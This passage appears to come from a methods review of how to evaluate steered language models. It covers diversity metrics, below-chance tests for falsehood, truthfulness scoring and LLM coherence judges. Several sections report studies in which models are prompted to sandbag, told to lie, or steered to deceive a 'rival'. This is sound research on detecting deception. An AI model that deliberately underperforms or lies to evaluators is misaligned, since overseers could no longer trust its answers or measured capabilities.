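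*On the Evaluation of Neural Code Summarization* (2021) found that BLEU scores changed with the version of NLTK, a Python library for processing text. When smoothing was off, some versions left zero precisions out of the mean, which would give the same true answers a score of about 0.41. One of NLTK's smoothing methods also inflated scores in several versions. A study should therefore name the program, its version, the smoothing method and the longest run of words counted.

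### Set size, length and segmentation

Self-BLEU tends to rise with the number of references, because each n-gram has more chances to match. Suppose a particular word pair has a 2% chance of appearing in any one other output, independently of the rest. With four references, as in Buzzard's sets of five, the chance of at least one match is about 8%. With the ten references that Srivastava uses, it is 18%. With a thousand, a match is almost certain. A steering study should therefore use the same number of outputs at every strength, even after discarding failed ones.

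Length affects self-BLEU because long references contain more n-grams to match, which raises the score, and because the brevity penalty lowers the score of short outputs. Suppose most answers have 20 words and one breaks off after five. Even if every n-gram in the short answer appears in the others, the penalty reduces its score to exp(1 − 20/5), or about 0.05, so a truncated copy gets the low score expected of an original answer.

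If a second answer also breaks off after five words, the brevity penalty can disappear, because many programs use the length of the closest reference. Self-BLEU may then jump although the model has produced only one more truncated answer. A program that gives each empty reply a score of 0 would also rate a hundred of them as having no overlap, although they are identical.

Self-BLEU also requires dividing the outputs into comparable units. Srivastava split long texts at line breaks, kept segments of at least eight tokens, and compared each of up to 40 segments with ten others. In one comparison, self-BLEU rose in some training runs and fell in others, but it fell in all five when Srivastava divided the same texts into 50-token windows instead. In some other settings, too few segments met the minimum length. A similar minimum in a steering study might exclude the most badly truncated outputs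 without the researchers noticing.

### Normal scores on damaged text

Srivastava provides strong evidence that a normal diversity score does not guarantee quality. The experiment fine-tuned GPT-2 on its own output for nine generations. Srivastava varied the temperature used to generate the training text, then sampled every finished model with the same settings. The study measured quality separately with "cross-perplexity", each model's perplexity on human-written text it had not seen in training.

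The table compares the ninth generation with the original model. The first three result columns show changes in scores on a 0-to-1 scale, and the last shows the factor by which cross-perplexity rose.

| Training temperature | Self-BLEU-4 | Distinct-2 | Rep-4 | Cross-perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.197 | −0.485 | +0.460 | 7.8 times |
| 1.00 | −0.019 | +0.024 | 0.000 | 3.8 times |
| 1.10 | −0.060 | +0.335 | −0.006 | 8.1 times |
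| 1.50 | −0.067 | +0.337 | −0.006 | 109.8 times |

At a temperature of 0.90, the text became more repetitive and the segments more alike, so all three text metrics worsened. At 1.50, all three improved, although cross-perplexity rose more than a hundredfold. The changes switched sign at a temperature of about 1, where the metrics hardly moved even though cross-perplexity nearly quadrupled. At that temperature, the ninth generation used 43% fewer distinct words than the original model in texts of equal length.

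The temperature at which the sign changed depended on other settings. When Srivastava limited the training text to the most probable tokens with a top-p of 0.8, self-BLEU changed sign at about 1.23 instead of 0.99. Researchers therefore can't assume that a given temperature will leave the metric neutral.

Srivastava's models are small and the damage came from training, so the numbers don't apply to steering. But the same cancellation could happen if a steering vector produced shared loops on some prompts and word salad on others, or if the text changed from one fault to the other across a sweep of steering strengths. Srivastava recommends reporting several diversity measures at a stated text length, together with an independent measure of quality.

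### Diversity of steered text

Steering studies have begun to measure diversity across outputs, though usually not with self-BLEU. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026) steered the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 models to generate training examples for classifiers that detect unfaithfulness to a source text, toxicity, hallucination and sycophancy. They tested ten steering strengths and four ways of building the steering vector, with one response of up to 256 tokens to each of 100 prompts.

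They measured diversity by the compression ratio of each set and the share of distinct 4-grams. Diversity, as measured by compression, fell as steering got stronger in seven of the eight combinations of model and concept, with correlations as strong as −0.93. The exception was sycophancy in the smaller model, where the correlation was +0.73. A correlation of −0.93 means that the decline was steady, but it doesn't measure the size of the decline.

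The team also measured vocabulary variety within single responses. It fell less, and for unfaithfulness and toxicity it barely correlated with strength, so the responses for those concepts probably became more alike without each one becoming much more repetitive. The evidence is indirect because compressing a whole set of outputs also picks up loops inside single outputs. Compression is therefore better than self-BLEU at catching outputs that each loop on a different word, but worse at separating loops from stock replies.

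Response length also complicates these results. Stronger steering mostly shortened the smaller model's responses and lengthened the larger model's. Deshpande and colleagues cut responses to the median length of their set, which they say only partly removes the length bias. The median can change with steering strength, so cutting responses to the same length at every strength would make the comparison fairer.

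Steering can increase or reduce diversity. *Want Better Synthetic Data?* (2026) steered models to write text in languages with little training data. It measured diversity by the share of distinct three-character strings and the average distance between the texts' embeddings. When the prompts contained no examples, steering generally increased diversity, particularly in smaller models. In some cases, steering deeper layers towards higher quality reduced diversity, especially in Gemma 2 27B.

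No published study seems to have tested whether self-BLEU can detect collapse in steered models. The closest is probably *A Dominant Self-Conditioning Direction Drives Repetition in Unconditional Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026), in which Zhang, Chen and colleagues steered diffusion models away from repetition. These models feed each prediction into the next revision step. The team calculated the average difference between these predictions for highly repetitive and less repetitive texts, then subtracted it during generation.

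In the model LangFlow, this reduced the average 4-gram repetition rate from 3.98% to 2.72%, while self-BLEU rose from 18.9 to 20.0 on a scale of 0 to 100. In another model, Plaid, repetition fell from 3.95% to 2.82% and self-BLEU rose from 19.7 to 21.0. Self-BLEU should have fallen if it were a good detector of loops. The original loops probably differed between outputs, and the prose that replaced them may have had more phrases in common. But both increases are small, and the study was not designed to test the metric.

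Zhang and colleagues also found that strong steering could reduce the quality of the set while single outputs were still improving. At higher strengths, the single outputs got worse too, and repetition increased again. This hints that set-level measures might detect excessive steering early, but that would need a direct test on activation steering.

Yao and colleagues tried a variant of self-BLEU that measures single-word overlap between segments of the same text. They tested it by repeating each of 1,000 texts five times. N-gram repetition separated the repeated texts from the originals by 0.95, and the self-BLEU variant by only 0.1. They used n-gram repetition in their steering experiments, and it was clearly the better choice for finding loops.

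### Comparing with unsteered answers

Zhou and colleagues replaced self-BLEU with backward BLEU, which scores human-written test sentences with the model's outputs as references. If the model produces only a few kinds of sentence, many human sentences will have no match and the score will be low. On image captions, SeqGAN, an adversarially trained model, wrote sentences about as close to human ones as a conventionally trained model did. But its backward BLEU-4 was lower (0.285 against 0.332), so its outputs covered less of the variety in human captions.

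A steering study could use unsteered answers in place of the human sentences. In the four-capitals example, the true answers would score 0.82 by BLEU-2 against the fluent false answers, because only the cities differ. They would score 0 against either set of loops, the word salad, or "That is false". Unlike self-BLEU, this comparison would not make different loops look like healthy variety. It would still give a low score to a correct answer in new words, such as "It's Canberra", and it could not distinguish a stock reply from broken text.

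## Measuring falsehood directly

Perplexity, repetition rates, distinct-n and self-BLEU can help rule out degeneration. If all of them look normal, the steered model is probably still writing ordinary sentences, but those sentences may be true, false or irrelevant. Telling which requires comparing them with an answer key.

A damaged model also gets many questions wrong, so an answer key alone can't distinguish falsehood from degeneration. A researcher also has to know whether the steered model is wrong more often than it would be by guessing. Clinical psychologists have long used the same comparison to detect people who fake memory loss.

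### Scores too low for guessing

In a forced-choice test, a person must choose between a right answer and a plausible wrong one, guessing if they don't know. *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* describes using this test on a defendant who claims to have forgotten a crime. The examiner takes details of the crime from police reports and asks about them one by one. A defendant who remembers nothing should be right about half the time, while one who remembers and deliberately picks the wrong answers will score well below half. Psychologists call this method symptom validity testing.

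The binomial distribution gives the probability that someone who guesses on n questions gets k or fewer right:

P(X ≤ k) = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here p is the chance of guessing one question correctly, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i questions out of n. Suppose a steered model gets 30 of 100 two-option questions right. With p = 0.5, the probability of scoring 30 or lower by guessing is 0.000039, or about 1 in 25,000, so guessing is a very poor explanation. A score of 41 or lower would meet the usual 5% threshold.

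Below-chance accuracy is weaker evidence when there are fewer questions. A model that gets 3 of 10 two-option questions right has the same accuracy as one that gets 30 of 100, but a guesser would do that badly on 10 questions 17% of the time. Extra options also make the test harder to pass, because they leave less room below chance. On 20 questions with ten options each, a guesser gets none right 12% of the time. A study that tests several steering strengths should also lower its significance threshold, for example by dividing it by the number of tests (the Bonferroni correction). With eleven strengths, a 5% threshold becomes about 0.45%, and a score of 30 out of 100 still passes easily.

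A score near chance does not rule out deliberate wrong answers. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019) note in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* that many people who fake an impairment randomise their answers, and the test misses them. It would also miss a steered model that gave false answers to half the questions and true answers to the rest.

Some clinical tests set the cut-off well above chance. The Test of Memory Malingering shows people 50 simple drawings and then asks which ones they saw. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* says that a score below 45 suggests faking, because patients with real brain disorders do quite well on the test. A steering study could make a similar comparison, using models steered with random vectors of the same size in place of the patients. If a supposed truth vector lowers accuracy much more than the random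 vectors do, general damage is less likely to be the explanation, even if the score stays above chance. This is weaker evidence than a below-chance score, since some vectors may do more damage than others.

To score below chance, a model needs some information linked to the right answer, but that information may be a popular myth rather than the truth. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer falsely because of a misconception, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot. Most of the models tested in the paper scored below chance on the multiple-choice version without any steering. A low TruthfulQA score is therefore weak evidence about a steering vector's effect unless the study also reports the unsteered score. Using questions that the unsteered model answers correctly is better still.

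### Models that fail by choosing a letter

Cacioli (2026), in *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested whether the clinical method works on language models that have been told to do badly. Three small models each answered 500 ten-option questions in each of physics, law, psychology and economics under four kinds of instruction, 24,000 trials in all. One instruction told the model to underperform deliberately, as if it were much weaker. For each of the 12 combinations of model and subject, Cacioli ran a binomial test against the chance rate of 0.10, with a significance threshold of 0.01/12.

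None of the 12 scores was below chance. The lowest was 0.156, for Llama-3-8B on law. Despite the instruction to do badly, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini gave the same answer as under an honest prompt on 61% to 89% of questions, depending on the subject. Llama did change its answers, but it moved towards the middle of the list, choosing E for 31.8% of questions and F for 26.1%. On physics questions whose right answer was E, telling Llama to do badly raised its accuracy by 32.7 percentage points.

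Another instruction told the models to pick the option least likely to be correct. The accuracies were as follows.

| Model | Physics | Law | Psychology | Economics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.030 | 0.120 | 0.054 | 0.024 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.054 | 0.084 | 0.030 | 0.030 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.108 | 0.151 | 0.343 | 0.247 |

Only four of the eight Qwen and Phi scores would pass the corrected test, although Cacioli writes that they all would. Each score comes from about 167 questions. With that many questions, a score of 0.030 passes but 0.054 does not, because a guesser would score 0.054 or lower about 2.5% of the time, far more often than the corrected threshold allows. Qwen's law score is above chance. Across all four subjects, though, Qwen scored about 0.06 and Phi about 0.05, both clearly below the 0.10 expected from guessing.

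Qwen and Phi could therefore identify and avoid answers that were likely to be right, but the general instruction to underperform did not make them avoid those answers. Likewise, a steering vector that makes a model "worse" in some general way might never push its accuracy below chance, even if the model still works well.

Llama's preference for E could have come from how the exam's authors ordered the options. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, tested this by rotating each question's options by one to nine places. ("Sandbagging" is deliberate underperformance.) Llama chose E for 51.2% of questions in the original order and 49.9% after rotation, even though the rotation had changed the text of option E in every question.

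After rotation, Llama's accuracy was 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A. If all the right answers had been at A, Llama would have scored well below the chance rate of 10%, and a researcher could have concluded that it was avoiding right answers. Its preference for certain letters was only a tendency, however. After rotation, it chose the same letter for 37.3% of questions and the same text, at a new letter, for 19.7%.

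Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, told Llama-3-8B to work out the right answer and then avoid it. A model that follows this instruction should score below chance, but Llama chose option "I" on 99.9% of the questions and scored 0.099, almost exactly chance. It also chose "I" every time when the prompt described the answer format but contained no question.

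Counting how often the model chose each letter would reveal this. Cacioli summarises the counts as an entropy, scaled so that 1 means the model used all ten letters equally and 0 means it always chose the same one. The entropy fell from 0.971 under the honest prompt to 0.006.

A model can favor some answer letters and still respond to the questions. When told only to underperform, Llama-3-8B chose E about half the time but was still more likely to be right on questions that it had answered correctly under the honest prompt. Under the two-step instruction, this link almost disappeared. A model that systematically avoids right answers should be wrong most often on the questions it can normally answer. Steering studies could check for this pattern with little extra work, because they already have the unsteered answers.

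### Balancing the test

The simplest protection against letter preferences is to shuffle the options separately for each question, preferably after choosing the questions. If a study keeps only the questions that the unsteered model answered correctly, the right answers may be concentrated at the letters that model chooses most often. A steering vector that only changed which letter the model chooses most often could then push accuracy below chance.

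True/false tests have a similar problem. Suppose 80 of 100 statements are true and a steered model answers "False" to all of them. It scores 20%, and a binomial test puts the chance of scoring that low by guessing at less than one in a billion, even though the model's answers don't depend on the statements. With 50 true and 50 false statements, it would score 50%.

Averaging the accuracy on true statements and the accuracy on false ones has the same effect:

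balanced accuracy = (accuracy on true statements + accuracy on false statements) / 2

If a model says "True" with probability q regardless of the statement, its accuracy is q on true statements and 1 − q on false ones, so the average of the two is always 0.5. The average can fall reliably below 0.5 only if the model says "True" more often to false statements than to true ones.

The two accuracies should still appear separately. Campbell, Ren and Guo (2023) reported them this way in *Localizing Lying in Llama*, where they told Llama-2-70b-chat to lie about easy true/false statements. They kept only statements that a smaller model in the same family judged correctly with a probability above 0.85, so ignorance was an unlikely reason for wrong answers. They scored each answer by comparing the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next token.

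At first, many lying prompts gave low accuracy on true statements but high accuracy on false ones, which suggested a bias towards "False". The generated text showed that this was because lies about true statements tended to begin with "False", while lies about false statements often had a few filler words before "true". Campbell and colleagues fixed this by starting the model's answer for it, with words such as "The statement is definitely". Accuracy with the best lying prompts was then close to zero on both kinds of statement, and the honest prompts reached more than 95%.

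They also produced false answers by changing the model's activations during a run with an honest prompt. They replaced the outputs of 46 attention heads, components that move information between tokens, with those from a run in which the model was lying. Accuracy fell from 96.2% to 19.5% on scientific facts and from 98.4% to 9.3% on companies. A model that had lost the information would score about 50% by guessing, so damage alone is a poor explanation for these results. On cities, however, accuracy fell from 83.9% to 48.2%, which damage alone could explain.

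### A truth direction at increasing strength

Steering can also make a model give the same answer every time, which an overall accuracy score may not reveal. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studied Gemma-2-9B in a simple game. The prompt gives the model a secret bit (0 or 1), which it should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Each trial uses a new code for which letter stands for which bit, so a preference for one letter can't look like a preference for one bit.

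Jayabahu trained a linear classifier, or probe, to read the bit from the model's activations in conversations with allies, then added the probe's direction to the activations in 1,000 conversations with rivals. The model was instructed to deceive rivals, so most of its answers were false even without steering. The table gives steering strength as a multiple of the typical length of the activations at the steered layer.

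| Layer and strength | Truthful when the bit was 1 | Truthful when the bit was 0 | Truthful overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 41.9% | 0% | 21.1% |
| Layer 32, −0.69 | 16.1% | 0% | 8.1% |
| Layer 32, +0.69 | 85.7% | 0% | 43.2% |
| Layer 24, −0.92 | 0% | 100% | About 50% |
| Layer 24, +0.92 | 100% | 0% | About 50% |

At −0.69 in layer 32, the answers were false far more often than chance for both values of the bit, so the model must still have been using the bit. At +0.69, the model looked more truthful overall, but mainly because it answered "1" almost every time.

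At layer 24, strong steering in either direction made the model give one answer regardless of the bit. Its overall truthfulness was about 50%, which could easily be mistaken for guessing. These results do not show whether the direction represents the truth of the bit or just a preference for one answer, because steering that made the model treat every bit as 1 would produce the same pattern.

The effect was smaller when Qwen2.5-14B had to work out the bit from a comparison. As steering strength increased from about −0.54 to +0.54, the share of truthful answers rose from 52.6% to 68.9% when the bit was 1 and fell from 18.6% to 11.4% when it was 0. This pattern did not hold at the largest positive strength, 1.07, where both rates were above their unsteered levels.

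A probe trained on conversations with both allies and rivals predicted the bit more accurately, but steering with it changed the answers less. In the first game, adding its direction at layer 32 of Gemma raised the rate of truthful answers when the bit was 1 from 36.5% at the negative end of the steering range to 52.4% at +0.69. The rate then fell to 43.1% at +1.37, which Jayabahu attributes to the damage that large interventions usually cause.

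Jayabahu recommends reporting deception rates separately for each true answer. Two models trained with rewards to play the game each gave rivals the same bit in every trial, so about half of each model's answers were bound to be false. This made them seem to deceive rivals in 46.5% and 53.5% of trials.

The study's best-known kind of below-chance result, such as 0.006, is an AUROC, not an accuracy score for answers. An AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a random trial with a bit of 1 higher than a random trial with a bit of 0. At 0.5, the probe can't tell the two apart, and at 0.006 it ranks them almost perfectly in reverse.

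This probe was trained on conversations with allies, where the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same, so it might follow either one. In conversations with rivals the two are opposites, so a probe that follows the required answer will rank the bits in reverse. The probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so they still encoded the true bit. A below-chance probe score therefore does not show that steering or training has erased the truth from the activations, and it does not measure what the model says.

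### A choice when the text has collapsed

Jayabahu counted the more probable of the two permitted letters as the model's answer. Many multiple-choice tests use this method because it requires no generated text and avoids having to interpret a messy reply. But it produces an answer even when the model can no longer write one.

Suppose strong steering has left a model about to write "Sydney Sydney Sydney". It gives "A" a probability of 0.00003 and "B" 0.00002, so the program records "A". If the program also rescales the two probabilities to add up to 1, it reports a 60% preference for "A", although the model had almost no chance of writing either letter.

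A study can detect this by reporting the total probability of the permitted answers before rescaling, which is only 0.00005 in this example. Campbell and colleagues flagged cases in which "True" and "False" were both too improbable. Cacioli's studies had the models write their answer as a letter. In the study of instruction complexity, at most 0.15% of outputs in any condition had no readable letter. This is good evidence that the models could still follow the format, but not that they could still write a paragraph.

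Longer options bring another problem. In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, each question has several true and false reference answers, and Lin and colleagues compute the probability of each one. The score is

score = Σ P(true answers) / Σ P(all answers)

The probability of a whole answer is the product of its token probabilities, so longer answers tend to be less probable. Suppose a vector damaged a model so badly that it gave every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 the same probability. A five-token answer would then be 50,000 times as probable as a six-token one. If the false answers in a test were usually shorter, this model would score far below chance, whatever the questions were. Random vectors of the same size are a useful control here too, because they should lower the score in the same way if damage is responsible.

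Scoring by probability can still reveal whether a vector moves a model's preference towards false answers. To show that the model would also state those answers, researchers should ask the same questions again and let it answer in its own words.

### Loops that count as wrong answers

Free-text answers avoid the forced choice, but someone has to decide which outputs are false. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Vahideh Zolfaghari candidly reports a steering experiment in which this labeling went badly wrong.

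Zolfaghari made two versions of each of five models, training one on correct answers and the other on plausible but incorrect ones. The steering vector was the difference between the two versions' average activations, scaled so that at a strength of 1 it was as long as the average activation at that layer. Zolfaghari added it to the version trained on correct answers while that version answered 60 TruthfulQA questions at each strength. A program compared the embedding of each output with those of a correct and an incorrect reference answer. The table shows the share of outputs the program scored as incorrect.

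| Model | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.0% | 78.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.3% | 43.3% | 43.3% | 60.0% | 61.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 50.0% | 45.0% | 55.0% | 60.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 50.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% | 48.3% | 55.0% |

The fifth model, Gemma-2-2B, had three training runs. None of the seven runs showed the steady rise in the incorrect share from −2 to 2 that a vector making answers more false should produce. In six runs, strong steering in either direction raised the incorrect share above its unsteered level. Damage could easily do this, whereas a vector that controls truthfulness should lower the share in one direction. However, many of the differences are small enough to be chance, since each rate has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points.

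The outputs give a better explanation. Zolfaghari read five from each condition. The unsteered outputs were coherent and on topic, but at steering strengths of 1 or more in either direction, many repeated a single token or short string dozens of times. Most of the steered Llama outputs in this sample were loops of this kind.

The similarity score could not distinguish such a loop from a false answer. If a model writes nearly the same loop for every question, the scores will depend mostly on how the references are worded.

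Scoring loops as correct or incorrect can produce a highly significant result that does not establish systematic falsehood. At a strength of 1, the program scored only 12 of Llama's 60 outputs as correct. A binomial test that assumed a 50% chance rate would give a probability of about 1.6 in a million, but the test does not apply because nobody knows how often a loop should fall closer to the correct reference by chance. The unsteered model's incorrect rate of 53.3% can't serve as the chance rate either, because its outputs were readable answers.

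Zolfaghari rightly draws no conclusion about whether the vector affects truthfulness. Nobody checked the fluency of all 60 outputs in each condition, so readers cannot remove the loops and recalculate the rates from the published figures. The study gives another reason to doubt the vector. A probe separated the activations of the two versions almost perfectly on the original questions, but did only slightly better than chance on reworded ones.

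Similarity scores can be unreliable even when the text is readable. Lin and colleagues compared three of them with human judgements of whether TruthfulQA answers were true. When the largest GPT-3 model was given a prompt that encouraged false answers, the scores matched the human judgements on 82% to 85% of its answers. Labelling every answer false matched on 88%, and a version of GPT-3 that the team had trained to judge truth matched on 94%.

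### Truthful and informative answers

Lin and colleagues score free-text answers for truthfulness and informativeness. An answer is truthful if it asserts nothing false, and informative if it reduces the uncertainty the question raises. "No comment" is truthful but uninformative, so a model that always gave this reply would score perfectly on truthfulness.

The table applies these definitions to the invented outputs about Australia's capital.

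| Output | Truthful | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | Yes | Yes |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney. | No | Yes |
| No comment. | Yes | No |
| (nothing) | Yes | No |
| Lantern of beneath quarterly the swim copper | Yes, as it asserts nothing | No |
| "Sydney" twenty times | Depends on whether the rater treats it as an answer | Depends on the same decision |

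An empty reply therefore counts as truthful here, but as a failure when a program searches for the word "Canberra". If stronger steering made a model give false answers at first and then empty ones, the model would appear to become less truthful and then recover.

Results for older, unsteered models show that a truthfulness score can be misleading on its own. Human raters scored all the answers. The last column is the informative share minus the share that was both truthful and informative.

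| Model and prompt | Truthful | Informative | Both | False and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, default | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 79.4% |
| GPT-3 175B, "helpful" | 58.1% | 63.3% | 21.4% | 41.9% |
| GPT-3 175B, "harmful" | 12.5% | 97.7% | 10.9% | 86.8% |
| UnifiedQA 60M | 58.0% | 49.2% | 8.0% | 41.2% |

The "helpful" prompt almost tripled GPT-3's truthfulness, but the share of answers that were both truthful and informative rose by only 3.2 percentage points. The 60-million-parameter UnifiedQA was as truthful as GPT-3 was with that prompt, mostly because its answers contained so little information.

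Steering can have the same effect. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods of steering models towards truthfulness. One of them, SphericalSteer, raised Falcon-7B's truthfulness from 32.1% to 62.9% but lowered its informativeness from 96.5% to 71.6%. The combined score, which appears to be the share of answers that were both truthful and informative, rose only from 29.1% to 37.7%. If so, about seven in ten of the additional truthful answers were uninformative. Dalili and colleagues sensibly use the combined score as their main measure, and their own method scored slightly higher on it, at 40.3%, with a much smaller gain in truthfulness.

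A study of steering towards falsehood should report the share of answers that are both false and informative. A vector that makes a model consistently give false answers should raise this share, while empty or incoherent replies should lower it. The study should also check the uninformative answers separately for coherence, because they can include polite refusals as well as broken text.

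## Coherence judges, and whether they punish falsehood

A reader can usually tell a false answer from a broken one at a glance, but a steering study may produce thousands of answers. Many researchers therefore have a second language model, the coherence judge, rate each one. A single rating can catch loops, word salad and empty replies. It may also fall when a fluent answer is false, depending on the judge's instructions, and one widely reused set is ambiguous about this.

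### From a prompt to a score

The judge receives the question, the answer and a description of the scale, and must reply with a number from 0 to 100. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, do not simply take the number that the judge writes. They follow a method from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 study by Runjin Chen and colleagues. A program looks at the judge's 20 most probable next tokens, keeps the whole numbers from 0 to 100, and averages them by probability:

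score = Σₖ k p(k) / Σₖ p(k)

Here p(k) is the probability the judge assigns to the number k. If it assigns 0.6 to "100" and 0.4 to "20", the score is 68. A middling score can therefore come from a middling text or from a judge whose probabilities are split between two very different ratings.

Some answers get no score. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), another version of *What Can We Actually Steer?*, treats an item as missing if the judge refuses or gives numbers a total probability below 0.25. A study should report how many items it loses this way, because broken text may be more likely to cause either outcome.

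### Two clauses in one prompt

Izawa and colleagues use the *Persona Vectors* prompt with GPT-4.1-mini. On its scale, 0 is for nonsense that is not valid English, 50 is for a somewhat confused, rambling answer, and 100 is for an answer that shows a clear understanding of the question and "contains no hallucinations or other signs of confusion". The prompt also instructs the judge to ignore whether the answer is correct or logical, because a coherent answer that is "completely incorrect could still score 100".

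*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) reprints this prompt along with a variant for tests that include answers in other languages. The variant changes "valid English" to "valid language", because a judge following the original wording could give a perfect French answer 0. Both versions contain the clauses about hallucinations and about incorrect answers.

The two clauses are compatible if "hallucination" means only a symptom of confusion, such as answering a question that nobody asked. But researchers often use the word for any invented fact, and the prompt doesn't define it. The table gives illustrative scores for the answers about Australia's capital under each reading.

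| Output | Falsehood lowers the score | Falsehood is ignored |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of Australia is Canberra. | 100 | 100 |
| The capital of Australia is Sydney. | 40 | 100 |
| "Sydney" five times | 5 | 5 |
| Lantern of beneath quarterly the swim copper | 0 | 0 |
| (nothing) | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a steered model gives 60 fluent false answers and 40 repetitive loops, and the study counts scores above 50 as coherent. If the judge penalizes falsehood enough to score the false answers at 50 or below, none of the 100 outputs counts as coherent, and steering seems to have destroyed the text. If the judge ignores falsehood, the 60 fluent answers count as coherent, and the researcher can then check whether they are false.

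The judge also has no reference answers, so it can penalise only the falsehoods it detects. Under the first reading, "Sydney" would probably lower the score, while a false birth date for an obscure poet might not. The coherence score would then depend partly on the judge's factual knowledge.

Other studies separate coherence from factual accuracy more clearly. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, describe a similar scale without mentioning hallucinations, and state that the score does not measure whether an answer is factually correct. Bas and Novak define coherence as internal consistency and fluency, and penalise hallucinations under a separate relevance score. The steered model's mean relevance was 44.0, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two prompted models. But the relevance score also penalises digressions, so the gap does not show how much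 the steered model made up.

Rajaram, Schwettmann and colleagues (2025), in *Line of Sight*, use "coherence" in a narrower sense, closer to grammatical soundness. They steered LLaVA-Next, a model that answers questions about images, to describe things that were not there. As they increased the steering strength, the model described a photograph of a chicken as a roast chicken and then as a pizza, all in readable English. By their definition, a flawless description of the wrong object would get the top coherence score and an empty reply the lowest, which separates coherence from accuracy, as a test for systematic falsehood must.

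### Cut-offs at 50 and 80

Cao and colleagues count an answer as coherent if it scores above 50. This is lenient, since an answer that rambles scores 50 under the *Persona Vectors* prompt. Izawa and colleagues print a reply that scored 52.8, about what to tell a team after missing a deadline. The reply is full of "you know" and "uh" and trails off without much advice. It would pass the threshold, which is reasonable if the aim is only to exclude text that has stopped making sense.

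Heyman and Vandeputte filter their training data at a coherence cut-off equivalent to 50, but compare steering methods at an average coherence of 80. They search for a steering strength that gives an average of about 80, then interpolate between the nearest results on either side.

The coherence level at which steering is compared with prompting can change the conclusion. In one experiment, ordinary difference-of-means vectors steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct toward evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The mean trait score was 74.8 at an average coherence of 80, but 34.8 when the steered answers had to be as coherent as prompted ones. Prompting scored 71.6, so steering looks slightly better than prompting at the first level and about half as good at the second.

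An average score of 80 is also different from a cut-off of 80 for each answer. As with the other metrics, the average can be high even when a minority of outputs are broken, so a study should also report the share of answers below the cut-off.

### A collapse that MMLU missed

Izawa and colleagues made coherence one of their main measures because standard benchmarks often missed the breakdown they saw in steered text. They steered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (a defeatist character). For each trait, they combined 20 held-out questions with ten system prompts, five asking for the trait and five for neutral behaviour. This gave 200 evaluation samples per trait, and they averaged the results over five runs.

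Steering added a difference-of-means vector to the residual stream at every response token. Strong steering reduced coherence whether it amplified or suppressed a trait, but coherence fell earlier and more steeply with amplification. This pattern appeared in all six personas and both models.

For every persona except hallucination, scores on the MMLU knowledge exam fell by no more than 0.5%, even at steering strengths where the text had become incoherent. Scores on IFEval, a test of following instructions, declined modestly, but coherence collapsed at lower strengths.

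Perplexity under the unsteered model showed no clear correlation with coherence. In Qwen, it rose by a similar amount in both steering directions, although coherence fell faster in one. In Llama, it followed coherence more closely, so the evidence against using it to measure coherence is weaker there. Some mismatch is expected anyway, because repetitive loops can lower perplexity.

The clause about hallucinations may have led the judge to punish made-up content, which could explain part of the gap between coherence and the benchmarks. The hallucination persona is the most likely to be affected, because its vector encourages the model to invent facts. But several results suggest this effect was small compared with the collapse.

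The team's human check used outputs that scored 80 to 100 for the target trait, and half of them also scored above 80 for coherence. Ten outputs for the hallucination persona met both conditions, so the judge rated some strongly hallucinating answers as coherent.

Heyman and Vandeputte used the same prompt and judge model, and their results support the same conclusion. Their best method for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a mean trait score of 99.2 across evil, sycophancy and hallucination, at a coherence of 80. No trait can score above 100, so hallucination must have scored at least 97.6. Near-constant fabrication therefore lowered coherence by at most about 20 points, far too little to explain a fall to almost zero.

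The sample outputs from Izawa and colleagues illustrate such a fall. In one series, the model had a humorous system prompt and answered a question about how to recycle household items.

| Steering strength (α) | 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour score | 87.9 | 91.2 | 86.9 | 68.8 | 55.9 |
| Coherence score | 78.3 | 45.6 | 10.7 | 2.2 | 0.3 |

At α = 1, the reply was still a numbered list about recycling, but muddled film references obscured the advice. At 2 and above, it consisted largely of the word "like". Such output is degenerate, so a judge that ignored truth should also give it a very low score. The humour judge, however, gave the last output 55.9.

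Even the output at α = 0 scored only 78.3 for coherence, perhaps because its jokes include a cat that lives in a fridge. Absurd content may therefore lower the score before the text breaks down, so a strict cut-off such as 80 could exclude text that is still coherent.

Changing where the vector acts provides further evidence. In each model, Izawa and colleagues found three attention heads in a single layer that contributed strongly to the personas, although hallucination in Qwen depended on a different layer. Switching off such heads sharply reduced the traits but left coherence and MMLU scores stable.

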